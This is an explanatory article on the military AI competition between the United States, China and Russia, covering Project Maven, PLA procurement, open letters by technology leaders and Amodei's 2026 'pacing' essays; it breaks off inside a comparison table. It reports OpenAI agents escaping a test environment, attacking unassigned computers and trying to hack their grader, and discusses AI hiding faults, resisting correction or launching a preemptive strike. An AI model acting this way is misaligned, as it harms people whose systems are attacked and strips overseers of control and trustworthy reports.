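# Military AI competition between the United States, China and Russia: technology leaders' warnings and the case that it raises catastrophic risk

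## What is a military AI race, and which disasters is it said to make more likely?

A military AI race is a competition between states to build and field artificial intelligence (AI) for war faster than their rivals. Since the mid-2010s, scientists, company founders and some officials have warned that a race between the United States, China and Russia could cause a war none of them wanted, or leave people unable to control the machines they built. Elon Musk's 2017 posts are the best-known of these warnings. Others think that falling behind is the greater danger, and some doubt that "race" is the right word for what the three countries are doing.

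The warnings concern catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of a nuclear war, a global pandemic or human extinction. Much of the wider debate about AI in war focuses instead on protecting civilians. In its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, fears that AI will speed up and widen warfare, make it less predictable and weaken human control over the use of force. The catastrophic scenarios involve the same problems on a far larger scale.

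### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition between two or more states to have the stronger armed forces. It has no fixed end point, because each state measures itself against its rivals and a gain on one side cancels a gain on the other. For example, Germany enlarged its navy from 1897, Britain was alarmed and built more battleships, and the costly competition continued until the First World War broke out in 1914. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races in general make war more likely.

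One common explanation of why states race is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes its rivals feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose two neighbours each want only to keep their own land. One fears an invasion and buys software that finds tanks in satellite images within minutes, so that it could stop an attack at the border. The same software would also help it to attack. The neighbour can see the purchase but not the intention behind it, so it buys a similar system and moves its missiles forward. Both states have acted in self-defence and spent a good deal of money, yet each would now have less time to decide in a crisis.

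Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea of the security dilemma, argued that it is worst when offensive and defensive weapons look the same and attacking has the advantage. Military AI seems to meet the first condition unusually well, since an outsider cannot tell from a data centre or a software licence how its owner intends to use it. It is much less clear whether AI favours the attacker.

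The account also assumes that neither side is bent on conquest. The usual counterexample is Nazi Germany, which was an actual aggressor and not a frightened state that its neighbours had misread. Anyone who sees China or Russia that way will instead conclude from the same facts that restraint invites aggression.

### The military race and the frontier race

The military AI race is happening alongside the frontier AI race, the competition to build the most capable general AI models, which have both civilian and military uses. The frontier race is mainly between private companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and code and can write, program and analyse.

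A country can do well in one of these competitions and badly in the other. It can build cheap attack drones without a frontier model, and its army will get little use from a superb model that it cannot get onto its own networks. One American official complained to the trade outlet DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Anthropic's model Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

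The two were easier to keep apart in 2017, when the Pentagon founded Project Maven to apply image recognition to drone video. Specialists often train such software for one job, using data from one field. Since then, general models have moved into the same systems. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The department also reported that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, within five months.

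Maven shows how closely the military now follows the commercial leaders. Claude was the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors. By June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had stated under oath that Maven was using xAI's model Grok, according to L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026). By September all Maven work had moved off Claude, and users were comparing ChatGPT with Grok. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the industry leader changes every month and "maybe every week". Buying on that principle ties the Pentagon's own progress to the frontier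 race.

Chinese purchasing records also support this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* reports that the PLA wanted tools to support decisions, improve sensors and merge data. More recent notices name commercial models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China released a joint investigation that cites several of these notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in detail. In January the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A request in May required four Chinese model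 families to run on an internal network with no internet connection.

That is possible because these models are open-weight, meaning their developers let anyone download the numerical values a model learned in training and run the model on their own machines. The notices are evidence of what the PLA wanted to buy, but the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

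Commercial advances by American companies can also help the Chinese military, which the Pentagon is trying to outpace. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found military researchers using the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

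### What armed forces use AI for

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that the weapon strikes when its sensor data match a general "target profile", so the person who launched it does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit or when. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of such weapons when they renewed their call for international rules in August 2026.

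A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends military actions to human decision-makers. The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, the main product of Project Maven. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The version that US forces in the Middle East used in 2024 drew on 179 sources of data. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in live satellite or drone video with a yellow box. An operator picks one, the system proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the operator compares them by time, distance and fuel. The order to strike goes out from the same screen. Language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and an analyst can ask them in ordinary English what the enemy may intend.

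AI can make targeting much faster. According to CSIS, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of at least one every 86 seconds.

People still check the software's labels and order the strikes. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. The term does not specify how long that person has to decide, or whether they have any information beyond what the machine supplies. The ICRC counts over-reliance on the software's output among the main dangers of decision support.

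In cyber operations, AI helps people find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computers or defend their own. One of the Chinese notices, from July 2026, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practice, and requested support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to IANS.

Early-warning systems use satellites and radar to detect missile launches. AI could help operators tell a launch from a harmless signal when leaders of a nuclear-armed state may have only minutes to respond.

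### The four outcomes

The simplest of the feared disasters is a weapons accident. An AI weapon might mistake a fishing boat for a patrol craft and fire on it. The ICRC notes that AI systems are especially prone to fail when an opponent tries to deceive them, for instance by tampering with their data. Opponents will try this in war. Most such accidents would be terrible but not catastrophic. They could become catastrophic if one flaw in shared software made thousands of weapons fail together, or if the country that was hit mistook the accident for a deliberate attack.

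Such a misreading can start an accidental escalation, but escalation can also happen without any malfunction. Two states' automated defences might respond to each other faster than officials could telephone one another. A false alarm might reach a leader with a confident recommendation attached. Software might also skew its answers towards what a commander already believes. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reported that the PLA's own newspaper had called for action against the "severe threat" of models that alter facts to suit their users' biases.

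Fear of being overtaken could lead a country to launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to answer an imminent threat. A government that expects to be much weaker in five years may prefer to fight now. In an AI race, the feared advantage is often superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If leaders believed, even wrongly, that a rival would soon have it and could then disarm them at will, they might start a war by striking the rival's data centres or laboratories.

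Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions. The risk depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. A developer can switch off a weak model that is poorly aligned, but the danger grows with capability because a system that outperforms its overseers might hide its faults or resist correction. This could begin in a company's laboratory, without any weapon or enemy involved. Competition could increase the risk because a developer with a rival close behind has less time to look for faults, and because military use would give such systems access to weapons and secure networks.

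As of late 2026, the leading models work as agents that can pursue a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics, but they still fall short of superintelligence. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the strongest American ones by some months. Methods for aligning and monitoring all these systems remain imperfect. Legislators have begun to treat AI capability itself as a security matter. In July, members of two congressional committees played a closed-door war game about how American infrastructure would be affected if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

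### The chain of claims

The argument is that competition makes these disasters more likely by putting governments, armed forces and companies under pressure to move fast. Under that pressure, they spend less time testing a system before they use it and leave people less time to review what it recommends.

Any of these steps could be wrong. An army that fears its enemy has a strong reason to test its weapons, because one that breaks down in battle helps the other side. Software may catch errors that tired people miss, so a shorter human review might do little harm. Even if every step is right, a country should not necessarily slow down by itself, because a less careful rival might take the lead.

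## What have technology leaders said about an AI race with Russia and China?

Technology leaders began warning of an AI arms race in 2015, when they wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons. By 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were debating whether to slow the whole industry down, and how far they could do so without letting China overtake the United States. Some people took part in both debates, and several changed their position.

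### Letters and posts about weapons

The first widely read warning was an open letter dated 28 July 2015, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people signed it within days, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). Max Tegmark is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that helped to organise the letter. The institute later counted 20,171 signatures in total (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, endorsed the letter, Computer Weekly reported in *Technology experts warn of dangers of artificial intelligence arms race*.

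The signers argued that if any major military power pressed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Because autonomous weapons need no rare material like the uranium in a nuclear bomb, factories could make them cheaply until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reached terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signers accepted that an army using machines would lose fewer soldiers, but expected governments to go to war more readily as a result.

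They worried that a cheap weapon would spread. They did not predict a war between great powers or name any country. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would have allowed defensive systems such as naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles. They noted that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is weak in one respect, because inspectors can look for a stockpile of nerve gas, whereas a software update might be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

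Walsh released a follow-up on 21 August 2017, Melbourne time, at the opening of the same conference series. IEEE Spectrum reported that the signers were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) lists Musk, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind founder, among them. The Future of Life Institute said it was the first time AI and robotics companies had taken a joint position on the subject.

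The founders addressed their letter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In December 2016 its members had agreed to begin formal talks on autonomous weapons, and 19 of them already wanted a ban. The first meeting was due to start on the day of the letter, but the organisers had cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions.

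In the letter, the founders warned of fighting "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend" (The Washington Times, 2017), an early form of the worry about accidental escalation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who signed as a founder of Element AI, said that autonomous weapons would probably lead to "a very dangerous escalation". The founders made a mild request, asking governments to find ways to "prevent an arms race in these weapons" (Stop Killer Robots, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2017). Fortune (2017) observed that only the accompanying press release asked outright for a ban.

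Musk went much further two weeks later. On 4 September 2017, according to The Moscow Times, he shared an article about Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. Musk wrote, "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science." He said competition for national superiority in AI was, in his opinion, the "most likely cause of WW3". In a follow-up, also quoted in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017), he added that an AI, rather than the countries' leaders, might start the war if it decided that "a preemptive strike is most probable path to victory".

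Musk made two different claims. In the post about national competition, governments presumably start the war, and Musk did not explain why they would. In the follow-up, an AI system starts it without any leader choosing war. For that to happen, a government would have to give the system the goal of winning, along with control over weapons or a way to get it, and the system would have to calculate that striking first offered the best odds. It could do this without malfunctioning if its designers told it to pursue victory but forgot to tell it that avoiding war matters more.

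Musk gave no evidence for either claim and proposed no remedy in either post, although in July he had called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for government oversight. In another post on the same day as those two, he predicted that governments would take AI from companies "at gunpoint, if necessary". Few people at the time were suggesting that private laboratories would become part of the military race.

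In July 2018, at a conference in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 people and more than 160 organisations signed, including Musk, Hassabis and DeepMind. The signers argued that one group acting alone could too easily start an arms race that no international body was equipped to manage. The pledge had no enforcement mechanism and covered only weapons that kill without a human decision, so a company could still sell targeting software to an army as long as a person approved each strike.

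### From weapons to general models

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise the government. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because they did not trust Russia or China to comply. But they wanted the United States, Russia and China to promise that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

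After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument moved from weapons to general-purpose models. In March 2023 Musk, Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They described an "out-of-control race" between companies rather than countries.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Some Chinese academics signed too. The statement doesn't mention arms races, name a country or propose a remedy,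 so people who disagreed about all of those could sign it.

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has treated military AI and loss of control over AI as separate risks. In his speech at the Nobel banquet, he warned of "lethal weapons that decide by themselves who to kill or maim", and then of a longer-term threat from machines more intelligent than people. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said he expected rival states to refuse to cooperate on weapons and cyberattacks, where their interests conflict, but thought they might cooperate to stop AI from taking over, because no government wants that. He compared this to US-Soviet cooperation to avoid nuclear war.

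Bengio warned about the AI race in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model close in ability to the best American ones. He told *The Guardian* that a developer can be careful if it believes it is far ahead, but that two developers that believe they are level will both speed up and may give less attention to safety. The same reasoning gives a cautious developer a motive to build a large lead, which other technology leaders were already calling for.

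In a *Washington Post* article in July 2024, Altman described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies shape AI and one in which authoritarian governments do. The same month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that China is good at espionage and would probably steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mainly hurt the United States and its allies, whose strength lies in open innovation. Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's releases in early 2025. He wrote that they made controls on exporting AI chips "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk quoted to him in an interview.

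In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead. Anthropic also wrote, in a paper of scenarios for 2028, that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in developing and deploying AI.

Even so, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis were both open to a somewhat slower pace, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Amodei said the obstacle was a rival state building the same technology at a similar speed. He likened selling AI chips to China to giving North Korea nuclear weapons. If China could not buy the chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

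### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei turned this idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI models without stopping development. He gave two reasons for pacing.

Amodei said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that, unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

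His other reason was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That summer, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked computers they had not been asked to attack. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He thought that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He presented this as a personal worry and did not explain how he had arrived at the timeframe. He also refused to treat the break-in as one company's failure, since other developers, including Anthropic, had had milder incidents.

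Neither reason has much to do with military competition. The agents belonged to an American company, no foreign government was involved, and recursive self-improvement would be hard to control even without rival countries. Amodei said commercial competition made the risks worse. He brings up military competition with China later, as the main limit on how far anyone can slow down.

He also said he had not supported the pause that others proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models show plainly how training can go wrong, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

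The plan has three steps, and companies and governments need not take them strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each leading company would let an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, work inside it with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once.
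- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

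Amodei says the "toughest dilemma" is that China may not slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and discusses passages in which he accepts that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. He says a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if those projects escaped the risks, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

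The American lead therefore limits how long American companies can delay on their own. If they were eight months ahead, they could spend six months on extra testing and still be two months ahead, but a ten-month delay would put them two months behind their Chinese rivals. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the actual lead of several months. By his own rule, American companies could take that much time only if their lead grew or China slowed down as well.

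Amodei therefore combined his call for a slowdown with measures to hold China back. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", stop smuggling, and crack down on the remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Each month these measures delayed China would give the United States another month for safety work.

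Bauschard, who agreed that the United States cannot simply stop, found two gaps in this. Amodei did not say what a country would have to lead in, or by how much, before it could dominate others. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained units, which a better model does not provide. Bauschard also noticed that Amodei describes advanced AI as something that may escape its makers when he writes about safety, but as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China. Amodei could reply that he covers both cases, since he says Chinese projects would be dangerous whether or not they kept control. That would still not explain how a lead in models becomes a lead in arms.

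### The replies

Altman agreed the same day "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators access like an employee's (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Leaders at Google had agreed too within 24 hours, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Hassabis had already said something similar in Davos.

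The replies differed in how much each leader committed to. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, a promise outsiders could later check, while Musk made no commitment. Martin thought the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was already winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow.

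Nearly 1,400 people working at leading AI companies also signed a statement calling for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the industry had not agreed on what to pace. It could limit the models' capabilities, the computing power used to develop new ones, or the share of a company's resources devoted to development.

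President Trump rejected the idea within days. According to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he saw AI leadership as a contest with China, and some of his allies dismissed the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Grech reported that Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" and that by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just endorsed.

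The Chinese government was no more receptive. Its foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering", and its commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, made the more substantial objection that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to cut off China's chips and widen the American lead in the meantime. The Chinese government could easily see this as a request to fall further behind before negotiating. Amodei did little to soften that impression when he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", a remark Shultz (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Singer, however, thought China's refusal might change if Chinese companies began to see catastrophic risks in their own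 models.

### Amodei's second essay

Amodei published a sequel at about the beginning of December 2026. It is mostly about American law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, set out the five things that Amodei thought any effective legislation should contain:

- a duty on companies to assess risks
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
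- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Amodei wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

He discussed China more briefly and more confidently than in September. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backed three bills on chips and chip-making equipment. Mowshowitz agreed about China but objected to Anthropic's larger strategy of trying to set an example of good practice from the front of the field. Mowshowitz argued that the company has to race towards superintelligence to stay there, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

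Anthropic also announced some slowdown measures, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The wait is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain, but a company can impose one on its own.

On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO wrote that American companies should not fully pause AI development unless China does too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China with export and security controls, while China limited its own development because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Both countries would then slow down without signing an agreement.

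### Who fears the race and who fears losing it

The table sorts eight of the best-known speakers by the danger they stressed. It is based on their public statements, which do not always match what their companies do.

| Speaker | Earlier emphasis | Later emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | The race and loss of control (2023) | The same (2025) |
| Yoshua Bengio | The race (2017) | The same (2025) |
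| Elon Musk | The race (2015–2018) | The race (2026), while supplying AI to the Pentagon |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Losing (2024) | No clear change |
| Eric Schmidt | Losing (2021) | Both (2025) |
| Sam Altman | Extinction risk (2023), then losing (2024) | Both (2026) |
| Demis Hassabis | The race (2015–2018) | Both (2025–2026) |
| Dario Amodei | Both, with more weight on losing (2025) | Both, with more weight on the race (2026) |

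Hassabis's position on weapons changed the most. He signed both letters and the 2018 pledge, but in 2025 he defended Google's decision to drop its own promise. Musk's business has changed more than his statements, now that the Pentagon uses Grok in Maven. This makes him a supplier to the military AI competition he warned about, though it does not break the 2018 pledge if people still approve the strikes.

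In March 2025, Schmidt and two co-authors argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence could provoke rivals to sabotage it. He still worried about falling behind, but he had come to think that trying to win outright was also dangerous.

In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but three years later he considered slowing down urgent because the models had changed. His view of China stayed much the same. People who fear both AI and a rival tend to propose conditional slowdowns, as he did, which would apply only if the rival also slowed down or only while their own side kept its lead. Nearly all of the 2026 exchange was about China, and Russia, which Musk had named alongside China in 2017, hardly came up.

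## Why are Russia and China the countries named?

Musk's September 2017 posts came shortly after the Chinese and Russian governments had tied AI to national power. In July, China's cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. On 1 September, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that the leader in AI would rule the world. China has since narrowed its lag behind the United States in general AI models to months. Russia has fallen far behind both countries in these models, but it still has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

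### What Putin told the students

Putin was in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow, for a televised "open lesson" about choosing a career, held on the first day of the school year. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch, according to GantNews. In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), Putin said that some countries had far more people than Russia and more effective technology. He said Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty, adding that he was talking about competitors and not enemies.

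Putin later told students that AI brought "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", and that whoever led in it would be "the ruler of the world". Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) also reports that he did not want anyone to gain a "monopolist position" in AI, and that he promised to share Russian know-how with other countries. He predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a country whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender".

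Most people remember only Putin's line about ruling the world. He had just told his audience that other countries had better technology, so the line sounds more like a warning about another country's monopoly than a Russian bid for one. His promise to share AI was also weaker than it seems. In the version GantNews quotes, the promise applied only if Russia became the leader, and Russia would share AI "like we are doing now with atomic and nuclear technology". Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad but does not share bomb designs, so it could honour the promise while keeping its military AI secret.

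The remark had a large effect anyway. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in a security journal, credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

### Russia's strategy and its limits

Russia had no national AI strategy until October 2019, more than two years after the speech. CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) translates it into English. Putin set goals for 2024 and 2030 meant to make Russia a leading AI power, but CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) found no budget, firm deadlines or means of enforcement. The government gave the job to a commission without saying who led it.

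Putin revised the strategy in February 2024, two years after he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. TASS reported that the roughly 40 pages of changes mention "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", meaning sanctions, as a source of new difficulties. CGTN (2024) reported that Russia also had its worst labour shortage in decades, with software development losing more workers to emigration than any other field.

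Russian companies build large language models. The best known are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Alice AI, from the internet company Yandex. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* describes an exhibition where Putin saw both. No Russian model is near the frontier. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Russian factories can make only much older chips, and Western export controls have blocked legal purchases of the best ones since 2022.

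A Russian law of July 2026 gives some idea of the gap between Russian and Chinese AI. To count as a large foundation model under the law, a program needs at least one billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training (Interfax, 2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the same month, has 2.8 trillion (Willison, 2026).

Putin met the heads of Russian technology companies at the Kremlin in April 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). He said Russia needed its own AI for defence because its sovereignty and very existence depended on keeping pace, and that it had to rely on "fully sovereign domestic products" (quoted in *Putin orders major AI project*).

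On 26 November 2026 Putin called for another update to Russia's national AI strategy, which now runs to 2036. His proposals, as listed by Luan (2026) in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, include digitising more data to train Russian models, getting private investors to help build data centres, and offering phone users a choice of AI models that includes Russian ones. He also wanted rules on what AI agents may not do without human control. Putin still spoke of leading the field. But according to Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026), he also said that Russia must not let itself become vulnerable to being cut off from AI by others. Most of his proposals would serve that more modest aim.

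### China's plan and its army's doctrine

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017. It wanted China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry, research and education, but the State Council also asked for AI to support military command, war games and equipment. It also wanted technology to move more easily between companies and the armed forces, a policy the Chinese government calls military-civil fusion. Unlike Russia, China had rich technology companies that could carry out such a plan.

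PLA leaders describe modernisation as a progression from mechanisation (adding machinery) to "informatization" (adding networks and data) and then to "intelligentization" (using AI and similar technologies). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA expects to win by paralysing an enemy's forces, striking the sensors, communications and command posts that hold them together, and that it wants AI to find those weak points quickly.

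Their study is the full version of CSET's review of more than 9,000 PLA purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, and many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. The PLA also hopes that decision-support systems will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers. This is worrying because inexperienced officers are also less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

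The requests are better evidence of ambition than of fighting strength. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, but they could not see classified purchases. A related CSET study of 2,857 contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years found that 1,560 organisations won at least one, but 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. Private companies have joined the older suppliers without displacing them. In a sample of purchases from 2020, CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts and concluded that AI was still a small fraction of the total. The studies counted different things, so their figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

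At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But in an earlier study of dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war, Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts worried that technical problems might keep the PLA from using AI well. A long purge of senior officers has made the doctrine even harder to put into practice.

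### How far behind are Chinese models?

The answer depends on which models one compares and how. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests, called benchmarks, into a single index and calculates how long Chinese models took to match American scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a similar calculation comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this roughly compares the two countries.

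Other sources compare models' scores at a single point in time. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on an internet forum, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate, which covers only cyberattacks.

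| Source and date | American or closed-model lead | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Time for Chinese models to match American ones across many tests |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | 4 months on average | Time for open-weight models to match closed ones |
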